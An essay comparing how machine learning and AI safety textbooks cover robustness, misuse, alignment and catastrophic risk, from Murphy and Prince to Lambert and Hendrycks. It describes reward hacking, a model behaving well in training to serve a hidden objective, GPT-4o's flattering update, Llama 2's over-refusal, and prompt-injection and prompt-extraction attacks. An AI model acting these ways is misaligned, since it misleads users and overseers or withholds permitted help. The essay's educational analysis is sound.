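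| Varshney | Chapters | Chapter, on disinformation | Chapter | No chapter |

"No chapter" means that no chapter title in the 2022 Princeton edition of Hardt and Recht, the 2023 MIT Press edition of *Fairness and Machine Learning* or the 2022 edition of Varshney refers to the concern, judging by the words "misuse", "control", "alignment", "catastrophe" and "existential". This is a weaker finding than "silent" because the books may contain shorter passages on the concern.

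Counting two of these entries as passing mentions is generous. Zhang and colleagues' entry for misuse is based on a remark in the earlier introduction that Ronald Fisher, whose statistical methods students still use, supported eugenics. Howard and Gugger's entry for catastrophic risk is based on the IBM case, which is a historical example rather than a forecast. A search of the March 2020 draft of their ethics chapter, from the start to the discussion of bias, found no match for "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence".

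Varshney's definition could cover catastrophic risk better than average loss does, because a disaster that has never happened falls under epistemic uncertainty and its harm would exceed any sensible threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention that machine learning systems might surpass human abilities, but only to say that the systems may need safety engineering either way. Their examples are surgical robots, self-driving cars, staff resignations and loans for solar panels.

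## Alignment and misuse in general textbooks from 2022 to 2024

Within a few months of its release in November 2022, millions of people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT, a neural network that could write phishing e-mails as well as essays and code. Three general textbooks came out around that time: the two volumes of Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2022 and 2023), Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), and Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024). Students use all three mainly to learn methods. Murphy has a chapter on robustness, Prince has one on ethics that covers alignment and misuse, and the Bishops have no chapter on any of the four concerns.

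### Murphy's caveats

Murphy's 2022 volume, subtitled *An Introduction*, ends its first chapter with a section called "Caveats", which comes before students learn to minimise any loss. Murphy warns that it is hard to design a loss function that captures everything people want. A machine may do very well on the function it has been given, and the designers notice only then what they forgot to include. He calls this reward hacking, as Amodei and colleagues did, and presents it as part of the "alignment problem", the gap between what people ask algorithms to optimise and what they want from them.

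Murphy considers two responses. The first is Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should infer the reward from human behaviour. Murphy objects that copying past behaviour too closely may be undesirable, and that the available data may be biased. The second is to build tools that help people make decisions but leave a person in charge, as an autopilot does. He concedes that such tools may do more on their own as they grow more powerful.

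### Murphy on robustness

The 2023 volume, *Advanced Topics*, has a chapter of about 35 pages, "Beyond the iid assumption", on detecting distribution shift, making models robust to it and adapting them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues had taught three kinds of shift, and Murphy adds a fourth, manifestation shift, in which the inputs for a given label change. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce different images of the same cancers. Bishop's correction for rare diseases does not work in this case.

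Another chapter teaches conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a program identifies skin conditions from photographs. The designer sets aside 99 labelled photographs not used in training and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the right answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new photograph, the program lists every condition whose score is at or below the cut-off.

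If the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its true condition is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the hundred. That score has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, so the list contains the right answer 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad program, but its lists are longer. A doctor could then look at every photograph with more than one condition on its list.

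The guarantee fails under distribution shift, and it holds only on average. If 90% of patients are in group A and 10% in group B, lists that are right for 95% of group A and 45% of group B are right for 90% of patients overall.

Murphy's sections on unusual inputs and on "typical sets" also help explain why novelty detection, the remedy Bishop suggested for strange inputs, can fail. Suppose a patient's record has 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of a typical patient's measurements add up to about 1,000. The record with the highest probability density has 0 for every measurement, and its density is about e^500 times that of a typical patient's record. No real patient would be exactly average on all 1,000 measurements, but a detector that rejects only inputs with low probability density would accept this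 record, even if it came from a broken machine.

The chapter ends with adversarial examples, including attacks on physical objects and defences based on robust optimisation. This kind of defence trains the network on the worst small change to each example:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest loss ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

The inner step searches for the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss from that change. The one-step method in Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook is a quick approximation of the inner step, so a network trained with it may still fail against a slower, more thorough attack. The designer also has to decide which changes to defend against. Rotating a photograph slightly can alter many pixels by far more than ε, but a person would still see the same panda.

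None of the 36 chapter titles in the 2023 volume refers to misuse, alignment or catastrophic risk. The words "catastrophic" and "alignment" do appear in the detailed contents, but they refer to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and to the alignment of protein sequences. Two dozen people helped Murphy write sections and chapters. Most were machine learning researchers at Google or universities, which may partly explain why the technical subjects got so much attention.

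### How Prince's last chapter came about

Prince recruited a philosopher, Travis LaCroix, then at Dalhousie University, to work on the ethics chapter of *Understanding Deep Learning*. In an interview, "RBC Borealis' *Understanding Deep Learning*", Prince says that he took the ethics of AI very seriously but was intimidated by the idea of writing a chapter on it, and that his editor at MIT Press encouraged him. In the book's acknowledgements, he writes that LaCroix did "the lion's share of the work". Prince mostly made the text accessible to engineers and fitted it to the rest of the book.

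The result is chapter 21, sixteen pages at the end of the book. LaCroix and Prince also released it separately as *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023), where they write that they aim to "start conversations" rather than give advice on being more ethical.

### Outer and inner alignment

LaCroix and Prince begin with value alignment, the task of making an AI system's objectives match human ones. They say it is difficult because people struggle to define their values completely and correctly, turn those values into an objective for a model, and make sure the model learns to carry it out. For example, doctors designing a program to decide which patients to see first may disagree about what makes a queue fair. If they agree, they still have to write a loss function that expresses their answer. Even with a suitable loss function, the program may rank patients badly if they differ from those in its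 training data.

A mismatch between the loss function and the true objective is a problem of outer alignment. LaCroix and Prince's example, like Sutton and Barto's, is a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which may produce many draws instead of wins. If the program earns 1 point per capture and nothing for winning, it can earn at most 15 points, because the opponent has 15 pieces besides the king. Once it has captured them all, it has no incentive to checkmate the king, because a draw and a win are both worth 15. A checkmate after three captures would earn only 3 points, so the program would avoid it if it could expect to capture more pieces.

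Inner alignment is the problem of making a model behave as intended even when the loss function is right. Suppose the can-collecting robot from Sutton and Barto's textbook earns 1 for each empty can and nothing for anything else, but every can in its training office is red. A policy of collecting cans and a policy of collecting red objects earn the same reward there, so training can't favour the first. In another office, the robot may collect red mugs and leave green cans on the floor, even though the reward was correct.

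LaCroix and Prince use "inner alignment" more broadly than Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019. In the textbook, the causes of inner misalignment include unrepresentative data and training that fails to find the lowest loss. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with a model that has learned an objective of its own and searches for ways to achieve it. The broader meaning is easier to teach and connects alignment to distribution shift, but it makes inner misalignment sound like something that more data or better optimisation would fix. A student could easily miss the case that most worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves a different objective, but later stops behaving well.

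LaCroix and Prince also distinguish technical questions about how to encode values from normative questions about which values are right. Technical work might prevent reward hacking, but the doctors can't use it to determine what a fair queue is.

### Principals and agents

Economists study what happens when one person, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. For example, a shop owner may pay a manager by the number of sales, and the manager may then give discounts so large that the shop loses money. The owner might not notice for months, because the manager knows more about the business. LaCroix and Prince apply this framework to a person and an AI system. Conflict can arise because the objective is misspecified or the person knows too little about what the system is doing.

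The comparison is a useful way to organise the subject. Bias and moral decision-making go under the first heading, and transparency and explanation under the second. It also explains why the two causes are worse together, since an owner who could see every discount would soon correct the pay scheme. The comparison is weaker for remedies. A manager has interests outside the job, so the owner can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal. The designer of an AI system can change the objective itself, but this helps only if the designer knows what is wrong with it.

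LaCroix and Prince describe two ways to build a system that makes moral judgements. Designers can write rules based on a moral theory or train a model on data. One such model learned from people's votes on moral dilemmas and combined their preferences into a decision. LaCroix and Prince note that some researchers doubt that a machine needs moral agency to be safe.

Prince and LaCroix describe three levels of transparency. At the functional level, people know the algorithm; at the structural level, how the program carries it out; and at the run level, what happened in a particular case, including the hardware and data. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, was transparent only at the functional level, because OpenAI described its design but kept the code and weights private. GPT-4 was not transparent at any level.

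Even complete transparency would not make a network with billions of weights understandable. The chapter therefore introduces LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. Suppose a network is used to decide on loans and an applicant is rejected. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, giving more weight to the cases closest to the real one. The simple model might show that a slightly higher income would have changed the result. It may be wrong about very different applicants, so it is more useful to the applicant than to someone checking the whole system.

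### Intentional misuse

The section on misuse covers face recognition, militarization and political interference, fraud, and data privacy. Governments can use face recognition to identify and silence protesters. Language models can write convincing phishing e-mails, and chatbots can make romance scams easier because people tend to attribute feelings and understanding to chatbots. LaCroix and Prince also warn of autonomous weapons and an arms race between states.

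Several of their examples are about technology that doesn't work. New York's transport authority expanded its use of face recognition after a trial in which the technology failed to detect a single face within acceptable parameters. Misuse is therefore a broader problem than in the earlier example of the fraudster with a working e-mail model, because an official can also do harm by believing a bad model's answers.

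LaCroix and Prince, whose two main subjects are alignment and misuse, recognise that openness helps people check whether a system is aligned but also helps anyone who wants to misuse it. They don't try to settle the matter, but ask students, in an exercise, to argue for and against open-source research. The right choice probably depends on the model. Publishing the code of a loan-approval program mostly helps the people it affects, while publishing a model that can write malware gives criminals a tool.

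A later section describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust a program's answers because they seem objective. This bias can weaken human control even when the reject option sends difficult X-rays to an expert. If the program also shows its best guess, an expert who has learned to trust it may simply agree.

The chapter's case study is a 2018 program that its creators said could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. LaCroix and Prince criticise its mostly white training data, its use of photographs from a dating site, and its apparent reliance on grooming and lifestyle instead of facial structure. The program's most obvious use would be to persecute people in countries where homosexuality is a crime.

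Some mathematics from the statistical textbooks would have strengthened the case. One headline gave the accuracy as 91%. If the program were right about 91% of both gay and straight people, and 5% of the population were gay, it would correctly label 4.55% of the population as gay and wrongly label another 8.55%. About two thirds of the people it labeled gay would be straight.

### Can machine learning be free of values?

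LaCroix and Prince use an argument from the philosophy of science to answer the many engineers who think that algorithms are objective because they are mathematics. They divide research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the result. Almost everyone agrees that values affect the first and last stages. Under the value-free ideal, scientists should keep moral and political values out of the middle two.

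Their best argument against this ideal concerns what philosophers call inductive risk. A model is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so any prediction could be wrong. To accept a prediction, someone has to make a value judgement that wrongly accepting it would be less harmful than wrongly rejecting it.

In Bishop's cancer example, a patient should be classified as having cancer when the probability exceeds about 0.1%. A programmer who keeps a 50% threshold because it seems neutral treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

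In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good reply in defense of the ideal, arguing that scientists can report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Bishop's advice to keep the probabilities separate from the loss matrix has the same effect. Values still play a part, because someone has to decide which patients to collect data from and when the probabilities are accurate enough to publish. Still, LaCroix and Prince's discussion would be stronger if it answered Jeffrey's reply.

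They also claim, less convincingly, that models are useful because they are value-laden. A thermometer is useful because people care about fevers, but no one's values affect the reading.

### Responsibility as a collective action problem

LaCroix and Prince address readers who may think their own work is too minor or too theoretical to matter. They reply that researchers can often choose their projects, their employers and how they describe their results. They also argue that responsible research is a collective action problem, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but individuals may gain by not cooperating.

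For example, suppose each of ten companies can run a safety test that costs it 3. Each test is worth 1 to every company, because an accident at one would damage them all. A company that runs the test pays 3 and gets back 1, so it loses 2 whatever the others do. But if all ten run it, each gets 10 for a cost of 3 and is 7 better off than if none had.

The chapter recommends honest communication about what systems can do and more diversity among researchers. Both are worthwhile, but neither changes what a company gains by skipping the test. In the example, a fine of more than 2 for companies that don't test would solve the problem. LaCroix and Prince also tell readers to question the structures in which AI work takes place, which might lead a student to think of such a fine.

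The thirteen exercises are mostly discussion questions. In one, students reformulate Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, for a loss function that is only a proxy for the true objective. In others, they discuss whether the author of a paper is responsible for its later misuse and whether the militarization of AI is inevitable. Students also program in two Python notebooks, one on reducing bias and one on explaining decisions. No notebook covers the chess program, although it would have been a good subject for one.

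### Existential risk in the first chapter

In both the June 2023 draft and the August 2024 version, Chapter 21 covers autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies, but has no section on extinction or on people losing control of AI. The two versions have the same sections and problems. A search of the August 2024 version from the end of the discussion of bias to the last problem finds no match for "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe".

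The first chapter of Prince's book has a section on ethics (1.4) that lists five concerns, the last of which is existential risk. Prince writes that people should be very cautious about building systems more capable than humans. At best, he says, such systems would put vast power in the hands of their owners, and at worst "we will be unable to control it or even understand its motives". This wording is from the online version of March 2025. The section is also on pages 12 to 14 in the printed edition and in two online versions from 2024, so there is no sign of a major change.

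The introduction and the last chapter may differ because different people wrote them. Prince seems to have written the introduction, while LaCroix wrote most of the last chapter, and philosophers of AI disagree about how much attention existential risk deserves. Still, it is odd that a chapter on value alignment doesn't return to what the introduction describes as the worst result of failed alignment.

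Problem 21.12 asks students about the motives behind the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warns of losing control of our civilization. The recommended reading, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, criticises it for focusing on hypothetical risks instead of present harms. An instructor who wanted a balanced discussion would have to add a reading that supports the letter.

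### Bishop and Bishop compared with Bishop in 2006

The new book by Christopher and Hugh Bishop opens with applications such as diagnosing skin cancer, predicting the shapes of proteins, generating images and writing text. These are much more impressive than the handwritten zip codes in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook. In the preface, the Bishops write that large language models show the first indications of artificial general intelligence. In 2006, a reader could reasonably have thought of machine learning as a set of tools for sorting data, so the case for discussing control was weaker.

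Coverage of safety has changed less than the technology. The book still covers the loss matrix and the reject option, now in the chapter on classification. The chapter on image networks has a short section on adversarial attacks, which the 2006 book could not have included in that form. The book again has no chapter on reinforcement learning, so it has no obvious place to explain misspecified rewards.

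| Book | Robustness | Misuse | Control | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murphy, 2022 and 2023 | Chapter | No chapter | Section | No chapter |
| Prince, 2023 | No chapter | Section | Section | Passing mention |
| Bishop and Bishop, 2024 | Section | No chapter | No chapter | No chapter |

As before, "no chapter" is a finding about chapter titles only, here judged by words such as "robust", "misuse", "control", "alignment" and "catastrophe".

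### Where to put the material

A separate last chapter has clear advantages. An expert can write it, students can read it without the mathematics of the previous twenty chapters, and an instructor can assign it in the first week. But it is the easiest chapter to drop when a course runs out of time, and Prince seems to have expected this. In the introduction he asks professors to raise these issues with their students, and he tells students to lobby professors who don't.

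On page 12, Prince explains reinforcement learning by saying that a designer might reward a chess program for capturing pieces, or only for winning. He points out that if the program is rewarded only for winning, it is very hard for it to learn which moves mattered. This is a good reason to reward captures. Some 400 pages later, in the last chapter, LaCroix and Prince use rewarding captures as their example of a badly chosen objective. A student who never reaches that chapter learns only the argument for rewarding captures.

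One more sentence on page 12 would have fixed this. Inductive risk would fit just as well into Prince's chapter on loss functions, where students could calculate what their own thresholds imply about how serious each mistake is. Murphy's caveats are better placed, since nearly everyone who opens the book will see them, but students get little practice in recognising a bad objective from a page at the front.

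Misuse is harder to place in a textbook because it doesn't fit naturally under any one method. A separate chapter is probably better, as long as the instructor gets to it.

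## Language model and engineering textbooks from 2023 to 2026

Alignment is harder to skip in a course on language models than in one that uses Prince's textbook, because it is one of the stages in building a chatbot. Students derive and program its loss function, much as earlier students did for linear regression. But "alignment" now has a narrower meaning than it did in Prince's book.

Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) is a long-established textbook on getting computers to process human language. Its third edition is a free online draft that they revise about twice a year. The August 2026 release has a chapter on post-training, the stages that turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tong Xiao and Jingbo Zhu, has a chapter on alignment. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from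 Human Feedback* (2026) is entirely about post-training. Lambert started it as a website in 2024 because he could find nothing online about some of the methods he used to train models.

### What "alignment" came to mean

Xiao and Zhu begin their chapter by noting that the meaning of "alignment" has varied between fields and over time. In machine translation, for example, it meant matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. They use it to mean fitting a model's outputs to what people expect. They doubt that better training text would remove the need for alignment, since it is nearly impossible to collect text that covers every task and adequately represents human preferences.

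Jurafsky and Martin's August 2025 draft opens its post-training chapter with a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut threatens to disconnect HAL, the spaceship's computer. They use it to introduce the problem of harmful text, such as wrong medical answers and abuse, and note that language models lack HAL's intentions and paranoia. They define model alignment as methods that adjust a model to "human needs for models to be helpful and non-harmful". Apart from the opening quotation, the chapter does not discuss disconnecting a model.

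In the same draft, a "base model" is one that hasn't yet been through this training, and an aligned model is one that has. These names help engineers tell versions of a model apart, but they define alignment by the training a model has had, so a model can count as aligned and still behave badly.

Some authors narrow the meaning of "alignment" further. *Preference alignment and retrieval-augmented generation*, a chapter in the programming book *Transformers in Action*, treats alignment and a technique for looking up facts as two ways to match a model to "user intent". Alignment methods also improve things unrelated to safety, such as dessert recipes, which are one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples.

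Lambert writes in *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook*, an article in his newsletter, that modern post-training was "born in the alignment field". Researchers wanted a way to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Companies then found that the same technique made chatbots more pleasant to use, and Lambert says that industrial post-training now has many more goals than the original one.

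### Turning comparisons into a reward

A base model only continues text, so when someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced the same request about the theory of gravity. Instruction tuning mostly fixes this by training the model on instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which adding just 500 examples of safe responses to a large training set made models much less harmful.

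In the next stage, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than writing a good answer. The chosen answer may still be bad. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one pair of answers to a prompt about whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the chosen one is that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin say such data still seem to help, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

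The designer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that raters prefer either one is 50%. A gap of 1 means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

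The loss on one comparison is

−log P(a rater prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is higher than the rejected answer's by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. The designer usually builds the reward model by taking a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it to make the average loss small.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning reflects an observable fact, such as who won a game, while a reward model is only a "noisy surrogate" for what people want. A reward model is also hard to inspect because its rule is spread over the weights of a large network. The designer of the cleaning robot could at least read the rule that rewarded it for each unit of dirt and notice the mistake.

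### The penalty for moving away

The final stage trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The designer maximises the average, over prompts x and the model's answers o, of

r(x, o) − β · log[ π(o|x) / π_ref(o|x) ]

Here π(o|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer o, and π_ref(o|x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The average of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the original. The August 2025 draft omits the logarithm from one version of this formula. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Jurafsky and Martin explain that without a penalty, training for high scores on a fairly small set of preferences would typically make the model lose what it had learned from predicting text.

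The best possible model under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(o|x) · e^(r(x, o)/β)

Suppose a user says something false. The original model corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing it in 55% of comparisons, so its score is higher by 0.2. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of answers that agree with the user |
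| --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

Jurafsky and Martin give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range. Within that range, training can turn a slight preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour, so the 45% who preferred a correction may almost never get one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The last formula connects rewards to probabilities, so it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the two models:

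r(x, o) = β · log[ π(o|x) / π_ref(o|x) ] + a term that is the same for every answer to x

The extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the language model and the original:

−log σ( β · log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The designer can train on the comparisons directly and keep two models in memory instead of four.

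The problem in the example remains with DPO. If β is 0.1 and 55% of comparisons favour agreement, the DPO loss is lowest when the model agrees 65% of the time, as before.

### Over-optimisation and flattery

Lambert has a chapter on over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the model's usefulness levels off and then falls. Unlike an overfitted model, an over-optimised one does earn more reward on new prompts, but the reward is an imperfect measure of usefulness. The model may give long, confident answers that are unhelpful, or repeat rare words that happen to raise the score.

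In one experiment in the chapter, researchers at Anthropic split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This is a good test for quirks of a single reward model, but it would miss a bias that the raters share. A taste for flattery, for example, would appear in both halves of the data and raise both scores.

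Raters do seem to share such biases. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports tests of reward models on pairs of answers in which researchers had exaggerated one feature. The models gave too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and the evidence suggests these biases come from the human training data.

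The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. When a user wrote of feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* says that OpenAI released the update on April 25 and withdrew it on April 28, and that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics. The model had been through alignment training, so it was aligned in that narrow sense.

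The opposite failure is refusing too much. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, on the grounds that harming processes "or any other living being" was unethical. Lambert thinks the training method is not solely to blame, because Meta also chose the data and decided how cautious the model should be.

Jurafsky and Martin's August 2025 chapter has a heading for the limitations of preference-based learning with no text under it. They say more in their new introduction from August 2026, where they describe a study in which a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to accept responsibility for things they had done wrong. In one exercise, students tell a model that its answer is wrong, whether or not it is, and then design a way to measure how often it gives in.

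### When raters disagree

The introduction also calls alignment "a very underspecified concept" and raises the question of whose needs and values a model should fit. The mathematics above gives each answer one score, as if all the raters were a single person, and so leaves this question out.

Lambert's tenth chapter is about this assumption. The preview from its publisher, Manning, titled *The Nature of Preferences*, lists among its topics why reinforcement learning from human feedback "will never be a fully solved problem". One reason is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

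Suppose five raters compare three answers to train a reward model. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but a reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives B the highest score. This is because B wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, including all five against C, while A wins only 6. If the designer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have scored higher than B. The choice of which bad answers to show raters can therefore decide which good answer the model learns to give.

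Counting wins in this way is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, an online textbook from Stanford, explains the connection between this method and DPO in its chapter on *Aggregation*. The chapter also covers Arrow's theorem and ways to avoid its impossibility result by restricting which preferences people can have. A later chapter covers whose preferences matter. Of these books, this one comes closest to LaCroix and Prince's distinction between technical and normative questions, and it teaches the mathematics and the ethics in the same course.

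### Safety in engineering textbooks

Other books are for people who build products around a model. Vijay Janapa Reddi's *Machine Learning Systems* grew out of a Harvard course and covers systems from small devices to data centres. The 2025 online version has separate chapters on responsible AI, security and privacy, and robustness. The second volume of the newer edition, *Machine Learning Systems at Scale*, devotes the last of its four parts to security, robustness, environmental sustainability and responsible engineering.

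In the first volume's chapter on *Responsible Engineering*, Reddi uses the distinction between verification and validation, which engineers already know. A system passes verification if it meets its stated requirements, and validation if it meets the user's real needs. Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification, because it makes as many bottles as its program specifies, but fail validation, because the owner needed bottles that someone would buy. This is a useful way to teach misspecified objectives, because an engineer who would dismiss a story about a runaway factory might still accept that the factory needs a validation test.

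Reddi's 2025 chapter argues that companies should care about responsible AI because biased predictions can lead to lawsuits and systems that nobody can explain may fail to get regulators' approval. These risks turn responsible AI from "philosophical ideals into concrete engineering constraints". The argument will persuade managers, but only about harms that a court, regulator or customer is likely to notice, and it gives a company little reason to test for a danger that no law covers.

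*Machine Learning in Production* (2025), based on a Carnegie Mellon course, covers safety, security, fairness and explainability alongside the ordinary work of building and running a product.

Chip Huyen's *AI Engineering* (2025) is about building applications on models that other companies have trained. Its chapter on writing prompts has a section on attacks, called "Defensive Prompt Engineering". Some attackers try to extract a product's hidden instructions, perhaps to copy the product. Others try to get the model to ignore its safeguards, or plant instructions in material that it will read. Huyen recommends defences in the model, the prompt and the surrounding software. For instance, the software can require a person's approval before the model changes a database.

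Huyen also advises measuring how often a system refuses harmless requests, not just how often attacks succeed. As in Bishop's rare cancer example, false positives can outnumber true ones when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 malicious ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if the product could help someone make a weapon, but not if it only gives advice about Linux.

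### What is now engineering, and what is missing

Robustness is now an established part of engineering, with its own chapters in Reddi's book and numerical tests that students can run. The treatment of misuse has caught up to a surprising extent. Chatbots made this possible because a refusal is an output, so designers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and measure how often it does. These methods work best on requests that look harmful. They work less well when a fraudster asks for a polite e-mail about an unpaid invoice, because an ordinary customer could make the same request.

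The two language model textbooks whose contents can be compared here contain almost nothing on catastrophic risk. A search of pages 1 to 15 of Jurafsky and Martin's August 2025 post-training chapter for "existential", "extinction" and "catastrophe" finds nothing. In their August 2026 introduction, they give existential risk one sentence, saying that sufficiently advanced models may pursue their own goals and cause mass harm. They state the worry fairly and don't dismiss it. They then list general remedies, such as post-training and having a security team attack the system. But post-training rewards answers that raters like, which a model with its own goals could also produce.

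No heading in the contents list of the 12 August 2026 edition of Lambert's book contains "safety", "misuse", "existential" or "catastrophe". "Control" appears once, in "Other Tools to Control Optimization". Lambert expects the consequences of misalignment to grow as society relies more on language models, and thinks alignment will then again become a more important goal of post-training.

Students now learn to plot, penalise and test for over-optimisation, the old problem of the badly chosen reward. They learn much less about the other half of control, which is correcting or stopping a system that is already acting in the world. Huyen's approval step is a start. This half matters most for agents, which are language models that can take actions by running other programs. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a planted instruction is much more dangerous in an agent, because the agent could empty a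 bank account instead of just producing bad text. They plan a chapter on agents, Chapter 12, but the August 2026 contents page marks it "not written yet".

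## Textbooks written about AI safety

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook and Lambert's each teach students enough to program the loss function that turns a language model into a chatbot, but contain very little about how people might lose control of one. Hendrycks (2024) instead opens *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* with a chapter on ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. The second chapter covers machine learning without mathematics.

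Several textbooks since 2023 have been entirely about AI safety, but they use the word "safety" in different senses. One book is about attacks on neural networks and ways to prove that an attack will fail. Another is about estimating how often a system, such as an aircraft's collision avoidance software, goes wrong. Hendrycks's textbook gives the most space to catastrophic risk. Varshney's related 2022 textbook took its definition of safety from engineering.

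### From a course for programmers to a book for everyone

Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and created MMLU, a widely used test of language models. He had already taught much of the book's material in the ML Safety Course, an online course for people who knew some machine learning. The course's *Schedule* includes the same risk equation and accident models. Five lectures had programming assignments, on subjects such as adversarial attacks and detecting unusual inputs. The last group of lectures, under the heading "Additional Existential Risk Discussion", covered the arguments for existential risk.

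Hendrycks's textbook begins with the risks of AI and is written for people who have studied neither AI nor philosophy. The publisher recommends it for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates in courses on AI safety, ethics or policy. Hendrycks wants to bring together scattered knowledge about AI risk, state the main ideas more precisely and make the subject easier to enter. The book's website has quizzes and discussion questions.

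The launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, explains the wider audience by calling safety "more than just a machine learning problem". The length of the chapters in the CRC Press edition, which has a 2025 copyright date, bears this out:

| Chapter | Pages | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | What could go wrong |
| 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 63 | How current AI systems work |
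| 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 | Monitoring, robustness and alignment of one system |
| 4. Safety Engineering | 62 | Methods from aviation, industry and medicine |
| 5. Complex Systems | 41 | Why networks and societies are hard to predict from their parts |
| 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | Which goals and values to give an AI system |
| 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 | Game theory, bargaining and evolution |
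| 8. Governance | 49 | Company rules, laws, treaties and control of computer chips |

The longest chapter in Hendrycks's textbook is about game theory. He deliberately leaves most present harms, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, to other authors and concentrates instead on large and sometimes irreversible ones. Howard and Gugger made nearly the opposite choice in their chapter on data ethics.

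### Four sources of catastrophe

Chapter 1 sorts AI catastrophes into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional harm. In an AI race, the cause is outside pressure, as companies or armies deploy unsafe systems for fear that rivals will do so first. Organizational risks are accidents that come from the complexity of AI systems and of the institutions that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that people can't control because of something in the systems themselves, such as a badly chosen goal.

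Hendrycks introduces malicious use with the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. He then describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system that designed drugs and had learned to avoid toxic molecules, and changed only its objective, so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.

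Hendrycks cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens. He argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, so if AI assistants raised it to 3 million, the risk would rise a hundredfold. That follows only if the newcomers are as likely to attack as the people who can already do it, and if they can get a laboratory and materials as well as knowledge. Hendrycks partly addresses access to laboratories and materials by reporting that the cost of gene synthesis has halved about every 15 months, which would make it 256 times cheaper in ten years, but he says much less about whether the newcomers would be as likely to attack.

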